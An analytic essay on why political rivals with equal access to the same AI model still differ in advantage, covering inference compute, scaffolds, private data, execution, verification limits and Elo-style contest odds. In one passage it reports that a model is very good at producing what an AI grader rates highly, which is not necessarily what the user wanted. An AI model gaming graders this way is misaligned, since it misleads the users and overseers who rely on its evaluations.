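# Sources of advantage when rivals share the same AI model

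## Equal access to a model and what it leaves unequal

Rivals have symmetric access to an AI model when they may use the same model on the same formal terms. A ruling party and its main opposition have symmetric access if both subscribe to the same commercial service, and so do two defence ministries that have each downloaded the same freely released system. Rivals with symmetric access mostly do not get equal strategic help. One side may buy far more computation for each question, surround the model with better software, give it information that the other side lacks, or be better at telling good advice from bad and acting on it. Researchers have measured some of these differences in firms, laboratories and games, but far less in politics, so much of what anyone can say about parties, governments and armies is inferred from other settings.

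### What the two sides share

The models discussed here are large language models, which are trained AI systems that take in text and produce text. A model's behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called weights, that developers set during training. In the first stage, the model gets, say, four words of a text and guesses the fifth, and the training software then adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained in a 2025 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so two parties that use the same model are using the same weights.

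Inference is running a trained model to answer a question, and inference compute is the computation this requires. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the usual measure of inference compute is the number of tokens a model reads and writes on a task. A token budget is a cap on that number. Ord compares training to an employee's schooling and inference to time on the job. An employee given a thousand minutes to write a client's report, rather than ten, has time for a second draft. Reasoning models use extra tokens in much the same way. Before giving a final answer, they write a long working text, usually hidden from the user, in which they draft an answer, criticise it and revise it.

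An agent is a model set to pursue a goal over many steps with tools, whereas a chatbot replies and stops. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes agents as able to inspect files, execute commands and create or change documents on a user's behalf. A model can do this only with a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it files, runs its commands, keeps notes between steps, checks results and splits a large job among several copies of the model.

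A party could combine these parts into something like a strategic adviser. If a prime minister were considering an early election, the adviser could forecast the result, plan the order of announcements, draft the speech, simulate the opposition's reply, and check the plan for legal or arithmetical mistakes. Human staff already do all of this, at least for those who can afford them.

### From a question to an action

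One way rivals with the same model can differ is in how they prepare a question before the model answers it. Suppose an opposition party wants to know whether to propose a motion of no confidence next month. If it has only a chat window, the model answers from its training and perhaps a quick web search. A party with engineers can use a scaffold that first collects the record of past confidence votes, the current polls and the rules of procedure, and assigns each to a separate agent.

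The answer also depends on facts that are not public, such as which members of the governing coalition are wavering and what they would want in return for defecting. The opposition's whips and the government's whips each have a private count, and the government's is probably better because the coalition's members are its own people. Private data here means information that only one rival can give to the model.

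Rivals who share a model can also differ in how much compute they have. With a small token budget, the model works through the most likely course of events, while with a large one it can work through and compare two hundred, each with different defectors and a different government response.

The model produces a memo, which has no effect until people act on it. Someone must judge whether the advice is right, the party's leadership must accept it, and every member must turn up and vote as agreed without leaking the plan. A well-advised party can still lose to a disciplined one through poor execution, which here includes judging the advice.

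Rivals with equal access to a model can therefore still differ in four ways: compute, scaffold, data and execution. These also depend on one another. If a party builds two hundred scenarios on a wrong whip count, its conclusions will be wrong however thorough and well argued they are, and an excellent plan helps little if the leader cannot tell it from a mediocre one.

### Ord's argument that equal service has ended

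For a while, there was a decent case for ignoring differences in spending on AI. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) compares that period to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as the man on the street corner, and no amount of money will buy either of them a better one. About a dollar a day bought anyone the best AI assistance available. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, makes the same point in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* and adds that equal access had kept arguments about distributive justice largely out of AI politics. Heavy users could always spend more by paying for tokens directly, but most people had little to gain from it.

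Users had equal access because training a model was a huge expense that the developer bore once, while each additional customer cost comparatively little to serve, so it made sense to sell everyone the same product cheaply. In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a reasoning model called o1, whose results on a difficult mathematics test improved as it used more compute on each question. The developer pays for this inference compute with every answer and cannot spread the cost over millions of users, as it can with training. OpenAI soon introduced a tier at ten times the price for the heaviest use of inference. Ord concluded that users with more money can now get more capable AI and that the era of similar service for all is over, and he repeated this in a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

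This argument carries over only partly from mathematics to political strategy. Ord expects extra inference to help most where there is a verifier, meaning anything that can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as a test for a computer program. He also expects it to help with work that calls for methodical reasoning and work that takes people a long time. Political strategy fits both of those descriptions, but it lacks a good verifier, because nobody can rerun an election to find out whether a rejected plan would have done better. The argument therefore applies more to the parts that can be checked, such as vote arithmetic, legal consistency and whether a budget adds up, than to the central judgement.

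Ord worried less about rich customers than about use outside the open market. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagined a developer, or its host country's government, using a million times the usual inference compute on a few questions of its own. A ruling party may have some hope of getting that kind of access, but its opposition has almost none. Ord also limited his whole argument to "the next couple of years" and said that access in the longer run could be very unequal or very equal, depending on what people choose to build.

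Usage data published since then, from both firms and individual subscribers, support him on the spread, though not on its consequences. According to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a subscriber at the 95th percentile of use on the $20 Plus plan uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber on the same plan. Both pay the same, so price does not explain the gap. Among companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the top tenth of business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as those in the middle in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. Some of this gap is an artefact, because OpenAI ranks the firms by the same quantity it then compares, but the ranking cannot explain why the gap tripled in five months.

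The people who build the models are among the heaviest users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges outside developers. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 67 cents a day, so the researcher's figure is some 900 times as high. This comparison overstates the gap, because a subscriber who uses the plan heavily gets more than 67 cents' worth of tokens a day at those prices. All these figures measure consumption, and none shows that the person who used seven times the tokens got better answers. OpenAI also sells the tokens, so it has an interest in treating low use as a shortfall.

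*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, questions how long a price barrier can last. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used roughly 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, a later OpenAI model used about 5 million to reach a similar score. The later model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold over the eight months. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the cheaper models' abilities.

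Falling prices help a poor party that needs to reach a fixed standard, such as a competently drafted bill. They help it less in a contest, because the richer side's budget also goes further. If an opposition waits a year for today's best advice to become affordable, the government will have moved on to better advice by then.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Ord's argument concerns compute and money. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) consider a wider range of factors in *Agentic Inequality*. They use "agentic inequality" to mean the gaps in power and results that can arise when some people have AI agents and others do not, or when some have better agents or more of them. They group the causes into three categories.

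An agent is available to a user only if it is legally and commercially on offer, the necessary infrastructure exists, and the user can afford and operate it. Sharp and colleagues argue that access to a model is not access to a working agent, because good scaffolding is still complex and a few providers hold most of it. Even if a model's weights are released to everyone, compute, engineering capacity and expertise become the scarce inputs, and better-resourced actors have more of each.

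Quality includes core intelligence, speed, reliability, the ability to use tools, and disposition, meaning behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness in a negotiation. These can vary independently. Quantity is the number of agents a user can run. More agents can search more paths at once, and several modest ones may outperform a single better one, but returns diminish sharply when the agents are too alike and their outputs overlap.

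Under the framework, two rivals with the same model can still differ in most respects. They are equal in the first layer of availability and close to equal in core intelligence, though a larger token budget can raise the latter. Tool use and reliability depend heavily on the scaffold and on the databases a side can connect, while speed and quantity depend on compute. Execution falls outside the framework's three headings. Sharp and colleagues treat oversight, domain knowledge and strategic skill as complementary factors, and note that these can make the benefits substantially different even where formal access is equal.

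The paper also argues that agents differ in kind from earlier technologies that spread unevenly. A user with many agents is more like the head of a workforce than the owner of a better tool, and rivals' agents may bargain or compete with each other directly, at machine speed. The argument is conceptual, and the paper contains no original measurements. It puts developing good metrics first on its list of research needs. It focuses mainly on individuals and organisations, though it predicts similar dynamics between states.

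The same paper also describes the opposite outcome as possible. Agents could do work that used to require expensive experts, so a grassroots group with broad access to agents could draft policy proposals and run a campaign that it could never have staffed.

### Why cheap advice might favour the weaker side

If a shared model gives two rivals the same amount of new expertise, the one that started with less should gain more. A government already has economists, lawyers, pollsters and a civil service, while a small opposition party may have six researchers. Adding a competent constitutional lawyer makes a large difference to a party that had none, but hardly any to a government that already has 39.

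A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what this depends on. In it, the value of advice is the square root of the amount a side has, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The government has 100 units of human advice and the opposition has 4.

| Case | Government | Opposition | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff only | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 to 1 |
| Model adds 96 units to each side | 14 | 10 | 4 | 1.4 to 1 |
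| Government buys 300 units, opposition 96 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 to 1 |
| Model triples what each side's staff can do | 17.3 | 3.5 | 13.8 | 5 to 1 |

If the government and the opposition get equal help from the model, the gap between them halves, as the levelling argument predicts. If the government outspends the opposition, the difference ends up larger than it was at the start, although the ratio still improves for the opposition. If the model multiplies the work of existing staff instead of substituting for staff a party lacks, there is no levelling at all. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI advice replaces expertise or requires it.

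There is evidence for replacement. Sharp and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff. They doubt that the effect would hold for agents that run whole workflows with little human input, since the studies looked at people using a tool. National figures offer weaker evidence. Among Plus subscribers, OpenAI found the highest average use of reasoning in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, ahead of many richer economies. But $20 a month is a larger share of income in those countries, so the people who pay it are probably unusually keen users, as the company acknowledges. High use in Pakistan shows that use in a poor country need not be low, but not whether an outmatched party there, or anywhere else, has gained on the government it opposes.

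## What more inference compute buys from the same model

Usage figures cannot show whether extra tokens improve answers. Researchers can test this in the laboratory by holding the model fixed, changing only the token budget and scoring the results. These tests show fairly clearly when a larger budget helps, but nearly all of them use mathematics, programming or examination questions, so their findings are hard to apply to political advice.

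### Ways to spend a larger budget

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. For example, halfway through analyzing a confidence vote, it may detect that it has the order of proceedings wrong and start again. A tight token limit would have ended its reasoning before it found the mistake.

An agent can use far more tokens, but its main obstacle is memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job exceeds that limit. Many scaffolds handle this with compaction, in which the model writes a summary when the record nears the limit and the scaffold replaces the older text with it. The agent can then continue for millions of tokens, but it loses whatever the summary left out. For example, a summary may omit a wavering member's remark that looked minor on the first day but matters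 on the third.

An agent can also submit an answer and then try again, either improving the first attempt or starting from a different idea. These methods all lengthen a single line of work, which researchers call serial scaling. Parallel scaling spends the tokens on independent attempts, and a person or program then selects one. In serial work, later steps can build on earlier ones, but an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In parallel work, a mistake in one attempt doesn't carry into the others, but the model also can't use one attempt's progress in another.

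### The odds of at least one success

Suppose a single attempt solves a problem with probability p. If attempts are independent, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | ~100% |
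| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Suppose one rival can run ten attempts at a problem and the other can run a thousand. If the model solves the problem half the time, the extra attempts add almost nothing, because both rivals will almost certainly solve it. The extra attempts help a great deal if the model solves the problem somewhere between once in ten tries and once in a thousand. On much harder problems, both rivals will usually fail.

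The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model share its blind spots. If the model lacks knowledge that a problem requires, p is zero however many attempts it makes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one family of small models that solved none of a set of competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

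Other models in the same study gained a lot. On a collection of real software faults, where each project's own tests decide whether a repair works, one model fixed 15.9 per cent with a single attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves is usually written pass@k, and Brown and colleagues found that it often follows

log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are both negative. With one attempt the right-hand side is just a, so a sets the success rate of a single try. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and pass@k creeps up towards 100 per cent. A curve drawn through the two software results has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It gives 27 per cent for five attempts, where the measured figure was 29.6. On the same curve, reaching 75 per cent would take about 7,000 attempts. The law fits some tasks poorly, so that last number only illustrates how quickly the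 price climbs.

The rise is slow because a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. The model solves the easy ones in the first few attempts, and each further success comes from a harder problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a related pattern from a mathematical model that treats reasoning as a search through learned skills. In that mathematical model, accuracy can rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

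### Finding the successful attempt

Having a correct answer among its k answers doesn't help a party that can't tell which one it is. If the party picks one at random, its chance of being right is still p, the same as if it had asked once.

Now give the party an imperfect verifier, which accepts every right answer but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones, and have the party choose at random among the accepted answers. However many attempts it pays for, its chance of ending up with a right answer cannot exceed

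p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If p is 1 per cent and f is 5 per cent, this ceiling is about 17 per cent. The party's chance of success is 8 per cent after ten attempts and 17 per cent after a hundred, and it is still 17 per cent after a million. A stricter verifier, with f at 0.1 per cent, would raise the ceiling to 91 per cent. After the first hundred attempts, the party should therefore spend its money on better checking.

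Brown and colleagues found a ceiling of this sort on mathematics word problems, for which they had no automatic check. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The researchers then tried to pick out the right answers, either by taking the most common one or by using a second model trained to score answers. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Voting fails when the right answer is rare because it selects the most common answer.

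Automatic checks have faults too. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the official tests rejected solutions already known to be correct.

### What larger budgets added in controlled tests

Brown and colleagues used models that are now old and asked most of them for short, separate answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in long runs. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. They ran three successive OpenAI releases and three of Anthropic's Claude models in the same simple scaffold, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens.

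The scaffold used compaction and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. It stopped a run early if a separate model classified three answers in a row as the same in substance. Each model attempted every task in five runs where the scaffold gave feedback on whether each submission was right, and in five where it only acknowledged receipt.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points |
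|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (replies to medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

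The two large gains have margins of error almost as wide as the gains themselves. The FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means that the models solved, on average, between one and two more problems. The figure of about 12 points is therefore a rough estimate that may not hold elsewhere.

The two gains of 0.3 in the table mean different things. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers nearly doubled a budget that was already large, so the early gains had already happened. On HealthBench, they multiplied the budget by more than 600 and gained almost nothing.

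AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes a model's ability as a curve of score against compute. On one group of technical tasks, success rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, and the latest models were still improving between 10 million and 100 million tokens. In the technical fields AISI tested, the number of tokens a task needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take to do it. A small budget therefore lowers performance most on long tasks, because it can run out before the model produces anything.

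When two rivals use the same model, the advantage of a larger inference budget depends on how much the model's performance improves between their two budgets. If it doesn't improve, the richer side's extra spending gains it nothing. If the model's performance has levelled off but a skilled person's would still improve with more spending, the richer side would do better to hire someone than to buy more tokens.

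Telling the model whether it was right made a large difference on one benchmark and little on most of the others. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the remaining three benchmarks. Some of the gain on the exam may come from elimination, because a model that learns its short answer is wrong can rule it out and guess again. Politicians don't get this kind of feedback from voters or foreign ministers.

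Without feedback, the models usually started repeating the same answer before they used up their tokens. On four of the five benchmarks, more than 90% of runs ended for this reason. A government with a huge budget could therefore find that its AI adviser stops before spending it all.

Achieving these scores in practice would also require a good judge, even in the condition without feedback, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success fell on most benchmarks, and it fell furthest on HealthBench, where models tended to reach a good reply and then make it worse. In a small pilot, a model acting as judge recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so selection without an answer key shows some promise.

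Of the five benchmarks, HealthBench looks most like advice because the model writes a free-form reply to somebody's situation, which is graded on doctors' criteria. One long run at the full budget produced a reply above a set standard in 50 per cent of cases. When the researchers split the same budget into ten shorter runs, at least one of the ten exceeded the standard in 78 per cent. Parallel attempts therefore produced better replies, but a user would have had to recognise them. The same split added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and only about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where an attempt needs millions of tokens to make progress.

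Newer models gained less from splitting the budget and generally did more with a single long run. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones did. If that continues, the same difference in budget will create a wider gap between two rivals each time their shared model improves, at least on the kind of work AISI tested.

Very large parallel searches make the most sense where software can check the answer. If ten thousand agents worked on one open problem in mathematics and a proof checker tested every attempt, f would be practically zero and the failed attempts would cost only money.

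### Judging proposals without an answer key

Ten thousand agents working on an election strategy would produce many memos, but no software could pick out the right one. The closest thing to a measurement of this problem comes from research planning, where people also have to choose between proposals long before anyone knows the results.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell the better of two proposals for research on AI safety. Ten experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with those verdicts an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time. Nearly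 all the others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

Suppose a party has eight plans and a judge compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament. If the judge picks the better plan 60 per cent of the time, the best plan has a 0.6³, or 22 per cent, chance of surviving all three rounds. That chance rises to 46 per cent if the judge is right 77 per cent of the time, and falls to 12.5 per cent if the judge chooses at random. Real plans would be harder to separate than the ones Baig and colleagues tested, because they kept only pairs with a clear gap.

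Fable 5 scored 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort and 60 per cent at its highest. It was the only model Baig and colleagues found to improve with more compute in both formats of the test. The test used so few pairs that each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so the result at most suggests that more compute helped.

Some of the errors would worry a political adviser. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that directly answered the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to, and removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points in a test on only 18 pairs. Similarly, if a leader asks how to win a snap election, a model might give a high rating to the plan that best answers the question when the better advice is to wait.

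A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* reasonably objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal for their first scores, and the models used thousands of tokens, whereas the agents in McFadyen and colleagues' runs could use millions. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a very large budget would affect judgement. It also treats experts' preferences as the correct answers, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for it.

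Evidence from ordinary office work points the same way, though it compares different models rather than different compute budgets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would a colleague's. The leading models averaged 65 per cent in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

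The models' failures on research tasks matter more here than the averages. They relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas, and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that settles for its first attempt leaves a large budget unused, and one that prefers its own work cannot serve as the judge in a parallel search that includes human proposals.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better research questions. Political strategists make a similar choice when they decide which issue to fight an election on.

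### When results come back

Models can still show good judgement in some research tasks. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they design experiments on eight problems in AI research. The model proposed an experiment, a separate agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then proposed the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the experimental compute (a factor of 2.3, 95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Sherburn gave the models the problems, so the test did not measure how well they choose questions, which Hall and Myers found difficult.

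Anthropic got a similar result with agents that try to train small models out of bad habits such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could check whether each fix worked on an objective benchmark and try again many times.

Feedback may explain why models judge proposals poorly but experiments well. A model that sees results need not be right at first, because it can make many mistakes and lose little from each. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models without that feedback. It had them write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. The test rewards predicting what people will do, which is different from having good ideas, though a strategist also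 needs some skill at prediction.

### The parts of strategy that somebody can check

Political work varies a good deal in how soon, if ever, anyone finds out whether an answer was right.

| Part of the work | What can check it | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Vote counts, parliamentary procedure, budget sums | Calculation and the written rules | Minutes to days |
| The wording of a message | A trial on a sample of voters | Days |
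| A forecast of a vote | The result | Weeks or months |
| A rival leader's response to a move | The actual response | Once, after the move |
| Whether to call the election at all | Nothing, since the alternative never happens | Never |

In the top row, a larger compute budget should work much as it does in programming. An agent can test motions against every rule of procedure and every combination of defectors, and discard those that fail. But these tests would not catch a wrong whip count.

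Messages are different because testing them takes more than compute. A model can write a thousand versions of a leaflet in an hour, but real voters have to read each one, and the party will run out of survey money long before it runs out of tokens. Forecasts can only be checked too late to help with the decision at hand, but a party that keeps a record over several years can learn which of its methods to trust.

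For the bottom rows, a party could try substituting something measurable, such as a poll lead, and setting its agents to maximise that. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) discusses AI research tasks where anyone can see whether a number went up, and points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. A poll lead in March may come from promises that lose the election in June. A party could also use a second model as the judge, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The more attempts a party submits to such a grader, the more likely it is that the highest-rated one merely suits the grader.

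That leaves people to judge the central choices, and they are not very reliable either. Among the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study, agreement across all judgements was close to a coin toss, at 53 per cent before discussion and 49 per cent after. Discussion seemed to help only when a researcher felt strongly confident, with agreement rising from 59 to 68 per cent.

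## When a larger compute budget wins a contest

A party's election result depends on how its rivals perform, unlike a model's benchmark score. Suppose extra compute gives the government a slightly better campaign plan than the opposition's. The government might then win nearly every time, as the slightly faster of two sprinters does, or only a little more than half the time, because luck matters far more than the difference between the plans. Researchers have measured how much compute matters in board games, where the same two players can meet thousands of times. Political rivals can't replay an election, so the games are mainly useful for showing what determines how often a small advantage leads to a win.

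### From a rating gap to the odds of winning

An Elo rating is a measure of playing strength, first used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has rating r_A and player B has rating r_B, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. If there are no draws, the odds that A wins are 10^((r_A − r_B)/400) to 1, so a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

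Now suppose a player gains s points each time its compute increases tenfold. If A has compute C_A and B has compute C_B, A leads by s × log₁₀(C_A/C_B) points. Putting that lead into the odds formula gives

odds that A wins = (C_A/C_B)^(s/400).

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) derives the same relation. The table shows the expected score of the player with the larger compute budget for several values of s.

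| Elo points per tenfold compute (s) | Twice the compute | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51% | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| 100 | 54% | 64% | 76% | 85% |
| 200 | 59% | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| 500 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% | 99.98% |

A player with a hundred times its rival's compute will very probably win when s is 200, but gains little advantage when s is 20. To win three games in four, a player needs 9 times its rival's compute if s is 200, 81 times if s is 100, and about 3.5 billion times if s is 20.

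The odds in this formula depend only on the ratio of the two budgets, so cheaper compute doesn't change them if both sides increase their use by the same factor.

The formula assumes that s is the same at every budget, which is often false. It also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. Elo ratings are useless for rock-paper-scissors, and they could mislead in politics, where a campaign that works against a cautious incumbent may fail against a populist.

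### Slopes in board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studies Hex, a game in which players take turns placing tokens and try to connect their two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 by having each one play itself. In the range where more training helped, ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Jones summarises this as a player with twice its opponent's compute winning about two-thirds of the time, though the fitted slope implies 70 per cent.

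The two-thirds figure matches the odds in a simple game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice its rival's compute holds two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. In the formula above, this is the case where s is 400. Jones wonders whether Hex works similarly, with each side holding a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, but treats the match as a coincidence until it appears in other games.

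The random-number game assumes each player can see which of its numbers is highest, but a party often can't tell which of its campaign plans is best.

Neumann and Gros found a gentler slope than Jones did in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago (a five-in-a-row game with a rotating board). The exponent was 0.55 in both, or 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. They don't know why the slope for Hex was so much steeper, though the two studies used different network designs as well as different games. In both studies, playing strength stopped rising when the programs approached perfect play.

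In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had used a similar estimate, 200 points, to plan its hardware.

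Each additional move that a program looks ahead multiplies the compute it needs. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, the program must examine 10,000 sequences to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead, so looking two moves further takes a hundred times the compute.

These slopes don't transfer directly to rivals who share a model. The results from Hex, Connect Four and Pentago concern training compute, which is the same for both rivals. Thompson and colleagues compared different programs over decades in which programmers were also improving the software, so some of the 242 points may come from better software. Jones also varied how much a trained network searched before each move, from 1 position to 512. More search made the same network much stronger at first, then the gains levelled off. Ten times the training could replace roughly fifteen times the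 search.

### One chess program against itself

The closest measured parallel to two rivals sharing one model is a chess program playing a copy of itself that has more time to think. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* (October 2021) tested this over 35,750 games with eleven programs of very different strength. The table shows how much Elo four of these programs gained from doubling the time per move.

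| Program (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws at 8 v 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (3700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Stockfish 11 (3500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 (3200) | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 (2700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

Fruit, the weakest of the four engines, gained about 400 points from each tenfold increase in time, and doubling its time helped about as much at sixteen seconds as at two. For Stockfish 14, the strongest, the gain from a tenfold increase fell from about 126 points to 80 as the time increased. Stockfish 14 scored only 67 per cent against a copy of itself when it had sixteen times as long.

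An older result in Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's own tests, was more lopsided. The side with eight times as long per game won 561 of 1,000 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 points. When the testers instead gave one side eight parallel threads, its lead was 179 points, so extra threads were somewhat less effective than extra time here.

Draws cause part of the flattening at the top. In a forum thread titled *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair argued that the gain per doubling falls much less when draws are left out. In the Stockfish 14 results, the copy with more time won about 13 per cent of games and lost about 3 when it had two seconds against one, a ratio of five to one. With sixteen seconds against eight, it won about 9 per cent and lost 2, still better than four to one. So it remained clearly the better player, but it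 rarely won. The two doublings in between gave ratios of about four and two, so these numbers are noisy.

How often the better player wins also depends on the starting position. The Stockfish project matched version 17 of its engine against version 14 with equal time, using two collections of opening positions. Version 17 led by 72 points when the openings were fairly balanced, and by 164 when they gave one side an early advantage and so produced fewer draws.

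Elections also differ in how much better advice can affect the result. Suppose, for illustration, that better advice adds one percentage point to a party's margin, and that unpredictable events shift the margin by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. In a tied race, the advice raises the party's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. If the party is trailing by 8 points, its chance rises from 2 to 4 per cent. The same difference in compute could therefore decide a close vote of confidence but make no difference in a landslide.

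There's a reasonable case that politics is most like the Fruit row of the chess table, because no party plays anywhere near perfectly and elections rarely end in draws. But deeper search makes a chess program more accurate because the rules specify exactly what position each move leads to and when the game is won. A political model that looks six moves ahead can only estimate how a coalition partner will react at each step, and its errors accumulate. The slope in politics could therefore be well below Fruit's, even if there is just as much room to improve.

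### Whether a poorer rival catches up

The advantage from a larger budget may also shrink over time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models with small budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best. They compare a developer whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The paper measures performance by training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Loss can only fall towards a floor, so the richer developer's gains get smaller and the gap between the two eventually narrows. The gap grows at first, peaking after about three years under one published estimate of how loss depends on compute and after about ten under an older one.

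Gundlach and colleagues expect faster convergence among people who only run models, because the cost of running a model of a given quality falls quickly. They make an exception for adversarial settings, where an opponent benefits from finding situations its rival handles badly. In those settings, a tiny difference in average loss could still have a large effect on who wins.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem about any measure of performance. The poorer actor's compute grows by a factor a each year, and the richer actor's by a larger factor b. If performance has an upper limit, the performance gap shrinks to zero because both actors approach the same limit. If performance has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly with compute C, the poorer actor catches up only if performance grows more slowly than log log C.

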